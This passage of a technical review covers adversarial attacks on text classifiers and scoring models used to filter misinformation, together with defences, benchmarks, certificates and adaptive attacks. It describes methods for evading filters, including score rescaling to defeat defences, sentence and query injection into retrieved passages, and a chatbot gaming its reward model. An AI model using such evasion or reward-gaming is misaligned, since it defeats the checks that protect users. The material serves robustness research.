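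Attacks on rumours and propaganda scored higher in the targeted setting against nearly every classifier. Against BERT, the best score on rumours rose from 0.20 to 0.39. This may be because most of the training texts for these two tasks are credible, so the classifiers favour that label and are easier to push towards it. An untargeted test would underestimate how vulnerable such a classifier is.

Some of the attacks that BODEGA counts as successes change the meaning of the text too much to be genuine. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples per task from BERT-ATTACK's runs against the LSTM. They judged that large changes in meaning had invalidated 8 of the 20 rumours and 5 of the 20 fact checks, but only one news article and none of the propaganda sentences. In one fact check, the attack changed the release year of *Hannah and Her Sisters* in the claim from 1986 to 1987.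 The evidence gave 1986, so the LSTM was right to change its answer, but BODEGA still scored this as one of the best attacks. News articles were less affected because they repeat their message, so a single odd sentence rarely changes it.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

According to the abstract, attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure is the relative difference in BODEGA score on one task. The table gives the best attack's score in the targeted setting. A lower score means the classifier is more robust.

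| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The 27% comes from fact checking, where 0.52 / 0.41 ≈ 1.27. On hyperpartisan news, the best attack scored 46% lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT. Gemma 7B was easier to attack than BERT on three of the four tasks, but two of the gaps are only 0.03 and 0.05. The targeted propaganda test can include only about 120 sentences, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. Averaged over the tasks, Gemma 7B did slightly better than BERT and Gemma 2B slightly worse. The small LSTM was clearly the weakest, but robustness did not vary consistently with size among the three pretrained models in these results.

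The kind of edit made a bigger difference. Of the false claims each model had flagged, DeepWordBug's typos got 27% past BERT but only 3% past Gemma 7B, while BERT-ATTACK's word swaps got 62% past BERT and 80% past Gemma 7B. Gemma 7B resisted typos better than BERT on all four tasks, but the best attack's score doesn't show this because the best attack usually swaps words. The models also differed in training as well as size. To save computation, the researchers trained Gemma by updating only a small set of added parameters, whereas they trained BERT in the ordinary way.

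### The CheckThat! 2024 shared task

In 2024, the CheckThat! lab, an annual set of competitions on detecting misinformation, added a task on adversarial robustness. According to the *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (2024), 46 teams took part in the lab. Six of them entered the robustness task, which Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*.

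The organisers used BODEGA's four tasks and added a fifth, on tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. They gave each team the texts to alter and code for querying two classifiers, an LSTM and BERT. A week before the deadline they released a third classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on examples from BERT-ATTACK. Teams submitted their altered texts and query counts, and the organisers ranked the teams by average BODEGA score across the 15 combinations of task and classifier.

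Query counts didn't affect the ranking, and the winning team, OpenFact, didn't report any. The runner-up, TextTrojaners, averaged more than 15,000 queries per rumour thread against RoBERTa.

The winning scores were much higher than the earlier ones. In rumour detection, OpenFact scored 0.65 against BERT, while the best earlier untargeted score on the same texts and classifier was 0.20. That low score, which had made rumour detection look like the most robust task, was therefore due in large part to weak attacks.

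The organisers then had people rate 100 of each team's successful examples, all from attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. In the table, the second column gives the official score and the others cover only this setting. The last column multiplies the share of changed predictions by the share of rated examples that kept their meaning.

| Team | Average score, all 15 settings | Predictions changed | Semantic similarity (BLEURT) | Meaning kept (people) | Changed × kept |
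|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

The human ranking is nearly the reverse of the official one, with a rank correlation of −0.89, partly because the raters saw only successful examples, so SINAI's failures didn't count against it. The last column corrects for this, and the two official leaders still come last. TextTrojaners' texts had the second-highest BLEURT scores for similarity to the originals, but people found that only 7% kept their meaning.

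Przybyła and colleagues point out that fact checking is especially hard because changing a year or a place is enough to change a claim. In an example from their instructions to raters, the false claim that the comic-book character Carol Danvers is a real person becomes the true claim that she is fictional, which a filter should let through. The official ranking may agree better with human judgement on news articles, but the organisers didn't test this.

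The raters were organisers and members of the competing teams, and they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their disagreement is far too small to explain a gap between 7% and 99%. SINAI's result has a different limitation, which is that the raters judged only the meaning. SINAI replaced letters with look-alike characters, which preserve the meaning but can look odd.

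### Attacks with 50 queries

Few platforms would let someone submit thousands of versions of the same post. Przybyła and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts per user per day, so they reran BODEGA with a limit of 50 queries per text. The table shows untargeted scores against BERT.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | Best attack, 50 queries |
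|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Propaganda | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Rumours | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

BERT-ATTACK ranks the words before it replaces any, so on a 700-word article it runs out of queries during the ranking and never succeeds. When the researchers let it choose words at random instead, its score on news rose to 0.07. The study's own attack got the best results on the three longer kinds of text. It rewords text with a language model, so it changes more with each query. This attack changed BERT's prediction for 30% of the news articles.

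A limit on submissions therefore protects a filter well against attacks designed for unlimited queries, but less well against an attack designed to work within it. The study also found that the larger Gemma models were not necessarily more robust than BERT.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts without knowing which attack had produced them. When they had a preference, they judged the language model's version closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. For fact checks, however, they found the older attacks' wording more natural in 60% of cases. These judgements are relative, so they don't show how many of the preferred texts kept their original meaning.

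The study gives the attacker the classifier's scores, while a real user would normally learn only that a post had been rejected. This makes the test harsher on the classifier than an attack by most users would be. But the test treats each text separately, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier texts, as in Lv and colleagues' attack.

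## Testing defences under limited attacks

When Przybyła and colleagues capped attacks at 50 queries per text, the same BODEGA classifiers looked far more robust. Limits on the attacker matter just as much when comparing defences, because a defence can do well simply because the attack is weak. Before 2021, researchers usually tested a new defence against a few attacks, with settings they chose themselves. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the first common benchmark for defences against word substitution and compared eleven of them under the same limits.

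### Four limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues attacked versions of BERT trained on AG News articles, which average 44 words, and IMDB reviews, which average 208.

| Limit | AG News | IMDB | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes per word | At most 50 | At most 50 | Long candidate lists full of poor synonyms |
| Similarity to the original | At least 0.84 | At least 0.84 | Texts whose overall meaning has drifted |
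| Share of words changed | At most 30% | At most 10% | Rewriting most of the text |
| Queries | 50 × number of words | 50 × number of words | Searches that succeed by trying huge numbers of texts |

The attacker can change 13 words of an average-length news article with 2,200 queries, or 20 words of an average-length review with 10,400 queries.

The researchers raised the number of substitutes to about 50, beyond which further increases hardly lowered BERT's accuracy. They set the share of changed words in a similar way. These limits keep the attacks close to full strength, but they don't ensure that readers would accept the altered texts. The similarity threshold comes from TextFooler, whose output readers had found too far from the original meaning. Some altered texts probably deserve a new label, and a defence gets credit for keeping the old one.

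The query limit also restricts greedy attacks less than it appears to. A greedy attack that tries 50 substitutes once for each word needs roughly 50 queries per word anyway, and TextFooler averaged 317 queries per article against undefended BERT. The limit mainly affects genetic and swarm searches, which the researchers left out because they were slow and performed poorly within it. The benchmark therefore measures robustness against greedy searches.

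The rules also bar the defender from using the attacker's list of synonyms, since a real spammer wouldn't share it in advance. Some earlier studies had trained their defences on the same list that the attacker would use. When Li and colleagues allowed this for a defence called SAFER, its accuracy under attack by TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

### How the ranking depends on the attack

The benchmark covers several kinds of adversarial training. The simplest, data augmentation, attacks the model and adds the resulting texts to the training data. It is effective, but the defender has to know which attack to prepare for. PGD-K and FreeLB avoid running a text attack by shifting the numbers that represent each word. At each training step, they look for a small shift δ that raises the model's error as much as possible, then train the model to give the right label anyway:

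minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(X + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where X contains the word vectors, y is the correct label, L is the error and θ stands for the model's parameters. The limit ε controls how far the vectors can move. ASCC restricts the shifts to the region between a word and its synonyms, since an arbitrary shift may not correspond to any real word.

SAFER and RanMASK instead classify many altered copies of each text and combine the results. SAFER replaces words with random near-synonyms, while RanMASK hides random words. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the attack columns based on 1,000 texts per dataset.

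| Defence | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-ATTACK | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
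| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

FreeLB++, the researchers' own variant of FreeLB, drops the limit ε and searches for longer. It was clearly the best against TextFooler, but seventh of the eleven defences against BERT-ATTACK on AG News, where even the original FreeLB scored slightly higher. RanMASK came first in that test, but on IMDB it came seventh against TextFooler and third against BERT-ATTACK. With 1,000 texts, each figure has a margin of error of up to 3 points, so differences in the middle of the ranking are mostly noise, but the larger reversals are too big for noise to explain.

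A defence's settings can affect its accuracy under attack more than the choice of method does. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased PGD-K's accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%, a bigger gain than switching to almost any other defence in the table. Li and colleagues tuned FreeLB++ but ran the older methods with the settings from those methods' original papers, so FreeLB++'s lead partly reflects the extra tuning.

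### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, criticise the 2021 benchmark for covering only text classification, two datasets and defences from before 2021. They also object to the common practice of attacking only a small sample of the test data. Their own benchmark uses six datasets in full and adds paraphrase detection, inference between sentences and commonsense multiple-choice questions. They test BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the newer BGE-M3, though not every model on every task.

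They chose defences that need no list of synonyms and work with any model design. Besides three kinds of adversarial training, they tested regularisation methods, which change how training rewards confidence:

- Label smoothing trains the model towards softer targets, such as 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%. An adversarial variant chooses the softer targets to be as unhelpful as possible.
- Flooding-X stops the training error from falling below a set level.
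- High-temperature training, which Wang and Lin call TTSO, divides the model's raw scores by a large number, here 10, before converting them to probabilities. Their own variant, TTSO++, adjusts this number for each text.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under attack by TextFooler, in percent.

| Defence | SST-2 (sentiment) | MRPC (paraphrases) | SciTail (inference) | SIQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
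| None | 7.8 | 6.1 | 42.8 | 58.0 |
| PGD | 8.8 | 5.3 | 43.3 | 58.4 |
| FreeLB | 6.4 | 6.4 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| TAVAT | 9.2 | 10.0 | 46.4 | 62.3 |
| Flooding-X | 5.4 | 4.8 | 43.3 | 58.0 |
| Label smoothing | 11.6 | 9.2 | 45.6 | 59.8 |
| TTSO | 45.6 | 46.4 | 51.3 | 59.2 |
| TTSO++ | 48.9 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 63.0 |

TTSO and TTSO++ have a large lead on sentiment and paraphrase tasks but a much smaller one on inference. On the common-sense questions, TTSO++ is less than a point ahead of TAVAT, an adversarial training method.

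This comparison is less favourable to adversarial training than the 2021 benchmark. Wang and Lin gave PGD and FreeLB five search steps, while Li and colleagues had found that robustness peaked at 10 steps for their version of PGD-K and 30 for FreeLB++. Wang and Lin also left out FreeLB++, which had performed best in the 2021 benchmark. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings instead of the 2021 limits, so the two benchmarks' figures are not comparable.

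The advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO is hard to explain by its design. Its temperature is

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty. With two categories, H(p) is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so T can only vary between 10 and 10.35. Wang and Lin's text also gives two opposite accounts of the adjustment, one in which uncertain texts get a lower temperature and one in which they get a higher one. The formula matches the latter. An adjustment this small seems unlikely to add several points of robustness, and differences between training runs could be responsible.

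### High scores from hidden scores

High-temperature training may have a larger problem. Attacks such as TextFooler use the classifier's scores to guide their search. If the scores barely change, they can't guide the search to a successful combination of swaps, even when one exists.

Suppose a classifier's raw score for "positive" is 4 higher than its raw score for "negative", which gives a probability of 98.2% for "positive". A swap that cuts the lead to 3 lowers the probability to 95.3%, so the attacker can see that it helped. If the developer multiplies all the raw scores by 10, the leads become 40 and 30, and both probabilities are within a trillionth of 100%. This doesn't change the label of any text, so the classifier is as easy to fool as before, but the attacker can no longer tell from the probabilities which swaps help.

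Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on DeBERTa with Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Making an undefended model extremely confident in this way raised its accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 17.8% to 54.4%. They found the same effect in DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method whose gradient-rescaling step had made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction.

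To get around this, the researchers adapted the attack in three steps:

1. They took the raw scores l for a set of labelled texts and found the temperature T at which the resulting probabilities, proportional to exp(l/T), best matched the correct labels.
2. They ran the ordinary attack on a copy of the model with its scores divided by T.
3. They tested the altered texts on the original model.

| Model | Accuracy under TextFooler | After rescaling the scores |
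|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.8% | – |
| Undefended, made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD with the same gradient step | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Simple rescaling removed almost all of the gain from DDi-AT, which had seemed to triple the model's robustness. It worked less well for models with very low confidence, so Raina and colleagues also searched directly for the temperature that made the attack most successful.

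The same paper introduces high-temperature training, which divides the model's raw scores by a large number during training. This makes the model produce scores that are further apart, which Raina and colleagues hoped would make labels harder to change. After rescaling the scores for a fair test, they found a real but modest gain. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one point.

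Wang and Lin report a much larger gain on the same dataset with a later version of DeBERTa, from 9.9% to 47.8%. They describe attacks with default settings and don't mention rescaling the scores before the attack. A model trained at a temperature of 10 will tend to be extremely confident once its scores are no longer divided by 10, so much of this gain may be the illusion that Raina and colleagues warned about. The two studies used different temperatures (10 and 200), so only repeating the benchmark with rescaled scores could settle this.

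Voting also hides the scores. Defences like SAFER can either average the raw scores of their altered copies or count each copy's predicted label as a vote and report the vote shares. Because the copies usually agree, the shares are often close to 100% and 0%. In the 2021 benchmark, switching SAFER from averaging to voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this increase to the loss of useful scores and recommend averaging for comparisons between defences.

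Hiding scores can still be useful in practice. An outside attacker who sees only near-certain probabilities may be unable to recover the raw scores and so have to use a label-only attack, which usually takes more queries. But scores can be hidden for any classifier, so a tester should hide the undefended model's scores in the same way before crediting the defence.

Randomness also makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose a defence samples 100 random copies of a text, and the classifier would label 90% of such copies correctly. The reported share will typically vary by about 3 percentage points from one query to the next, enough to hide a swap that lowers it by 1 point. An attacker would have to average nine queries to cut the variation to 1 point. An attack that doesn't do this may fail because of noise, or count a chance result as a success. Testers should therefore query each apparent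 success several times.

### Detecting and repairing edited texts

Some defences deal with altered texts before or after the classifier labels them, without changing the classifier. A repair method tries to undo the edits, while a detector flags the text so that the system can reject it or send it to a person.

Researchers often test these defences on adversarial examples made earlier by attacking the unprotected classifier. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tests Mask-Defense, a repair method that masks words in the incoming text, on 1,000 previously collected attacks that had succeeded against the model. With the defence applied, 98% to 99% of correctly classified clean sentences kept their labels. Reusing earlier attacks is a reasonable test against an attacker who doesn't know about the repair, but someone who does could look for edits that survive it.

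Raina and colleagues measured how much reusing adversarial examples can understate a defence's weakness. When they tested DDi-AT on examples made for the undefended model, its accuracy fell less than it did under the adapted attack.

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, presented a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are unstable. An attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its output tends to lie close to the boundary between two labels. GPS looks for signs of this in the classifier's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the whole text:

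1. It ranks the words by importance, in the best version by using gradients.
2. It masks each of the 20 most important words in turn and measures how far the embedding moves. For embeddings e and e′ before and after masking, the distance is 1 − cos(e, e′).
3. A small neural network reads the distances and importance scores in word order and decides whether somebody has altered the text.

Masking words moved the embeddings of attacked texts about 1.9 times as far as those of ordinary texts. The ratio was almost the same when the masked words were chosen at random, so the instability doesn't come only from the words that the attack changed. Ranking words by gradients still produced a better detector than choosing them at random in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack.

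GPS's accuracy averaged about 88% in tests where half the texts were adversarial. Tuck and Verma claim over 85% accuracy in their abstract, but five of the six results for BERT-ATTACK are lower, the lowest being 75.5%. A rival detector, which measures how sharply the model's error rises around a text, did better than GPS on four of those six. Tuck and Verma also compared GPS with *TextShield* (2023), a detector that combines several gradient-based measures. They had to rebuild it from the paper because its code was unavailable, so its results may not match the original's.

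The equal mix of attacked and ordinary texts makes a detector look more useful than it would be on a real platform. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are adversarial, and a detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will flag 90 attacks and 990 ordinary posts. Only about 8% of the flagged posts are attacks, so a platform that rejected every flagged post would mostly block ordinary users' posts.

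Attacks that change the correct label are a bigger problem for tests of repair methods than for tests of detectors, because a repair test usually counts a return to the original label as a success. *TextShield* reports a human check of 200 adversarial sentences, in which most had kept their correct label. The paper notes that many studies of defences omit this check.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS only on ready-made examples that had fooled the unprotected classifier. An attacker who knew about GPS could reject any swap that made the embedding less stable and keep searching for one that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Their results don't show how often that would work.

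### What an adaptive attack requires

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, and its design depends on how the defence works. Raina and colleagues' attack is a documented case for text classifiers, and it needed only one extra number, the temperature. For the defences described here, a tester would need to do at least the following:

- Attack the whole system as deployed, including any repair step, random copies or detector, and start a new search instead of reusing old examples.
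- Check whether the scores still respond to edits. If they are saturated, the tester should rescale the raw scores or switch to a label-only attack.
- Average repeated queries if the defence is random, and confirm each success on fresh draws.
- Change the goal function if there is a detector, so that an attack succeeds only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector raises no alarm.
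- Keep the same permitted edits as in the test of the undefended classifier, so that looser rules can't explain a drop in accuracy.

Averaging over nine queries for each candidate uses up a fixed query budget nine times as fast, so a defence might hold at 2,000 queries and fail at 18,000. Such a defence protects against an attacker limited to 2,000 queries but may not stop one who can make more. Plotting success against the query budget, for both the ordinary and the adaptive attack, shows whether a defence's protection depends on that limit.

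Even a good adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound for a given set of edits requires a proof.

### Certificates and the gap between two bounds

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved that some classifiers keep the right label for every permitted combination of word swaps. Each word has up to eight substitutes, chosen from its neighbours in an adjusted word-embedding space, and the attacker may replace every word at once. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ variants under these rules, so testing them one by one is impossible.

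Interval bound propagation tracks ranges of values instead of individual texts. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the word's vector could take if the attacker used any of the allowed substitutes. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible values after each layer of the network. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of substitutions can change the prediction.

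For example, suppose a classifier adds up one number per word and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. In a three-word text, each word has eight possible substitutes, and the numbers range from 1.1 to 2.0 for the first word, from −0.3 to 0.2 for the second, and from 0.1 to 0.6 for the third. The total must then lie between 0.9 and 2.8, so the answer is always "positive". This one calculation covers all 9³ = 729 versions of the text.

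The ranges can be too wide because the method doesn't track how the numbers depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. Failing to certify an input therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

Certified accuracy, the share of texts with a proof, is the lower bound. Jia and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 IMDB reviews and obtained the upper bound by running a genetic attack with the same permitted swaps. They compared a network trained on randomly altered reviews with one trained to make its certificates as strong as possible.

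| Training | Wrong before or after the attack | Unresolved | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word swaps | 648 | 349 | 3 |
| Certified training | 250 | 8 | 742 |

The network trained with random swaps has a robust accuracy between 0.3% and 35.2%. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for the 349 unresolved reviews, or the ranges may be too wide to prove these reviews safe. The network with certified training has a robust accuracy between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger attack could fool it on at most eight more reviews.

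This precision depends on a fixed list of edits. Jia and colleagues chose every substitute by comparing it with the original text, so one swap can't make new swaps available. They also tried to guarantee robustness by treating all linked synonyms as the same word, but chains of near-synonyms put 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", in one group.

Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they were unusable for BERT. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the classifier's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies it by classifying many copies of a text, with each word replaced by one drawn at random from a set of similar words, and outputting the most common label.

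The proof rests on overlap. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' sets of random replacements largely coincide, so the altered text produces many of the same copies as the original. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's set that any of its synonyms also has. If the attacker can change every word, the share of copies with any given label can move by at most

q = 1 − q₁q₂…q_L,

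where L is the number of words. The label is safe if the winning label's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q.

Suppose 95% of the copies get the correct label and 5% get the other one. The lead is 0.90, so q must be below 0.45. If each replaceable word has an overlap of 98%, a text with 29 such words has q = 1 − 0.98²⁹ ≈ 0.443 and gets a certificate. A text with 30 has q ≈ 0.455, which is just over the limit, so it doesn't get one. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 100% and don't affect q. Because SAFER estimates the shares from a random sample, its certificate has a small chance of error, which the tester can set to a level such as 1%.

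Ye and colleagues used SAFER to certify 87.35% of IMDB reviews for a version of BERT. Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy on the same dataset was only 39.5% under TextFooler. The two results are compatible because the certificate covers only swaps from SAFER's own synonym table, not other swaps or typos, and TextFooler took its words from elsewhere. Li and colleagues also trained their version of SAFER with a different list and averaged raw scores instead of counting votes.

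### What the defences cost

Certified training lowered accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. The network was only 86% accurate even on its training data, so training for robustness had made the task itself harder to learn. Jia and colleagues could trade some robustness for accuracy by giving the worst case less weight in training.

SAFER has a similar setting, the maximum number of random replacements per word. The table shows its effect on a small network and IMDB.

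| Replacements per word | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Going from 20 to 100 replacements barely lowers accuracy on ordinary texts and certifies many more reviews. Beyond that, the copies lose too much of the original text, and both accuracy and the number of certified reviews fall. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a larger drop in SAFER's accuracy on ordinary texts, from 96% to 82%, but the paper presents a rival method, so there was less reason to find SAFER's best settings.

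Adversarial training on shifted word vectors did not reduce accuracy on ordinary texts in the 2021 benchmark, where FreeLB++ was slightly more accurate than undefended BERT. But this kind of training is slower. Wang and Lin found that PGD took 4 to 10 times as long as normal training, FreeLB 2 to 3 times and TAVAT 3 to 4 times, while the regularisation methods added at most 30% to training time. Certified training took 2 to 4 times as long per pass through the data.

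Other defences need more computation for every prediction. In the 2021 benchmark, SAFER and RanMASK ran the classifier on 100 copies of each news article. GPS needs about 20 extra runs per text, although masking only five words preserved over 98% of its performance. Interval bounds are much faster to check. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

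## Defences against attacks they were not trained on

Spammers can switch to attacks that a classifier was not trained to resist. Three studies of adversarial training measured how far protection against one attack extends to others. The protection extends fairly well to similar edits, but it can disappear when the attacker inserts new text instead of changing existing text, or puts the same insertion in a different place.

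### Models that score texts

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, from February 2026, covers three kinds of model that give a text a score instead of a label. Retrievers turn a search query and every passage in a collection into vectors, and score each passage by how well its vector matches the query's. Rerankers read the query together with each top-scoring passage and rescore the passage. Reward models score a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

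A tester can treat all three as classifiers, because each is used to pick the better of two texts. Let s(a) be the score of the text that should rank higher, such as a relevant passage, and s(b) the score of the other. The model is right if s(a) − s(b) > 0, and an attack that edits b succeeds if it makes the difference negative. For retrievers and rerankers, the study counts an attack as successful only if the edited passage ranks first among all the candidates. In both cases, the goal function can be computed from the scores alone, whereas for a chatbot's free text somebody would have to judge whether each answer was harmful.

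The study still assumes the correct ordering, just as tests of classifiers assume the correct label. Its edit attacks can make up to 512 changes, with no minimum similarity to the original. One example starts with a passage about trees and a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. After 113 word swaps, the passage ranked first, but its second half now mentioned rats craving coffee. It still didn't answer the query, but it had become more relevant, so part of the increase in its score was justified.

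### Changing words and inserting text

The study tests three attacks that change the existing text:

- Rudimentary edits make typos and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement words.
- Language-model swaps use words that a model like BERT predicts for the gap, as BAE does.

Two other attacks insert text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a relevant passage or a good response and succeeds if the score rises at all. Query injection copies the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

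For most of these threats, the researchers made an attacked version x′ of each training text x and penalised the model for scoring it higher than the original. In its simplest form, the penalty is

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where a larger w means stronger training. They also tried PGD's shifts to the word vectors, and training on paraphrases. The table gives attack success rates against the reranker at medium training strength, in percent.

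| Trained against | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 | 3.08 |
| Rudimentary edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 3.05 |
| HotFlip | 85.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 21.8 | 2.96 |
| PGD shifts | 91.1 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 20.1 | 3.29 |
| Insertions | 96.2 | 100 | 95.9 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9 | 98.3 | 94.5 | 21.1 | 2.57 |

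Training the reranker against rudimentary edits or HotFlip helped against both, but not against inserted sentences. Training it against insertions almost eliminated successful insertions but left it about 2 points easier to fool with edits. That difference is small enough to be noise, but protection clearly did not transfer between edits and insertions.

Edit attacks have high success rates because the search is so long, so the number of edits needed shows more of the benefit of training. Training against rudimentary edits raised the average number needed from 122 to 270, counting each failed attack as 512 edits.

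The researchers also trained each model at three strengths to check whether stronger training went with greater robustness. For retrievers, stronger PGD training did go with fewer successful sentence injections (a rank correlation of −0.58, which measures how consistent the trend is rather than how large the effect is). But even the strongest PGD training lowered the success rate only from 31.2% to 27.0%, while medium-strength training against insertions lowered it to 10.2%.

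Reward models were a partial exception. Training them against insertions also cut the success rate of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, a larger reduction than PGD achieved.

### Combining the training methods

The researchers then trained each model on a combination of simple edits, HotFlip, PGD and insertions. They left out paraphrases, which had helped little. The table shows success rates without adversarial training and with this combination.

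| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary edits | 99.7 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 80.8 | 93.3 → 62.7 |
| HotFlip | 100 → 100 | 97.9 → 94.5 | 95.3 → 64.7 |
| Language-model swaps | 100 → 100 | 93.8 → 92.4 | 99.3 → 97.0 |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2 → 10.4 | 21.1 → 0.32 | 2.33 → 0.03 |
| Inserted query | 4.31 → 1.28 | 3.08 → 0.03 | – |

The combination gave the broadest protection, although the reranker trained only against HotFlip resisted HotFlip better (88.3%). The combination had little effect on performance on ordinary texts. The retriever's and reranker's average scores on standard search tasks rose by about a point, and the reward model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

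The row for language-model swaps is the most informative, because no part of the combined training used them. These swaps still succeeded at least 92% of the time against all three models. Combined training multiplied the number of edits they needed by 1.3 to 1.7, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 for rudimentary edits, which the models had trained on. Some protection therefore carries over to an unfamiliar way of choosing words, but much less than the other rows suggest.

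Reward models can also be exploited without a deliberate attack, because a chatbot in training learns to produce whatever scores highly, which may include responses that aren't good. The researchers trained chatbots with the ordinary reward model and with hardened ones, then had another language model compare their answers. It rated the chatbots trained with hardened reward models better in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with the ordinary one better in 39% to 43%. The gain is small, but the adversarial training had not simulated this kind of pressure.

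### Typos as practice for synonym attacks

A developer might prefer to train on implausible adversarial texts because they are usually faster to generate than plausible ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this approach on text in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They trained distilBERT for one pass on ordinary texts and four on adversarial examples, made with either DeepWordBug's typos or TextFooler's synonyms, and then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS.

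| Dataset | Trained against | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Survived TextFooler | Survived PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Nothing | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | Nothing | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| AG News | Nothing | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
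| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

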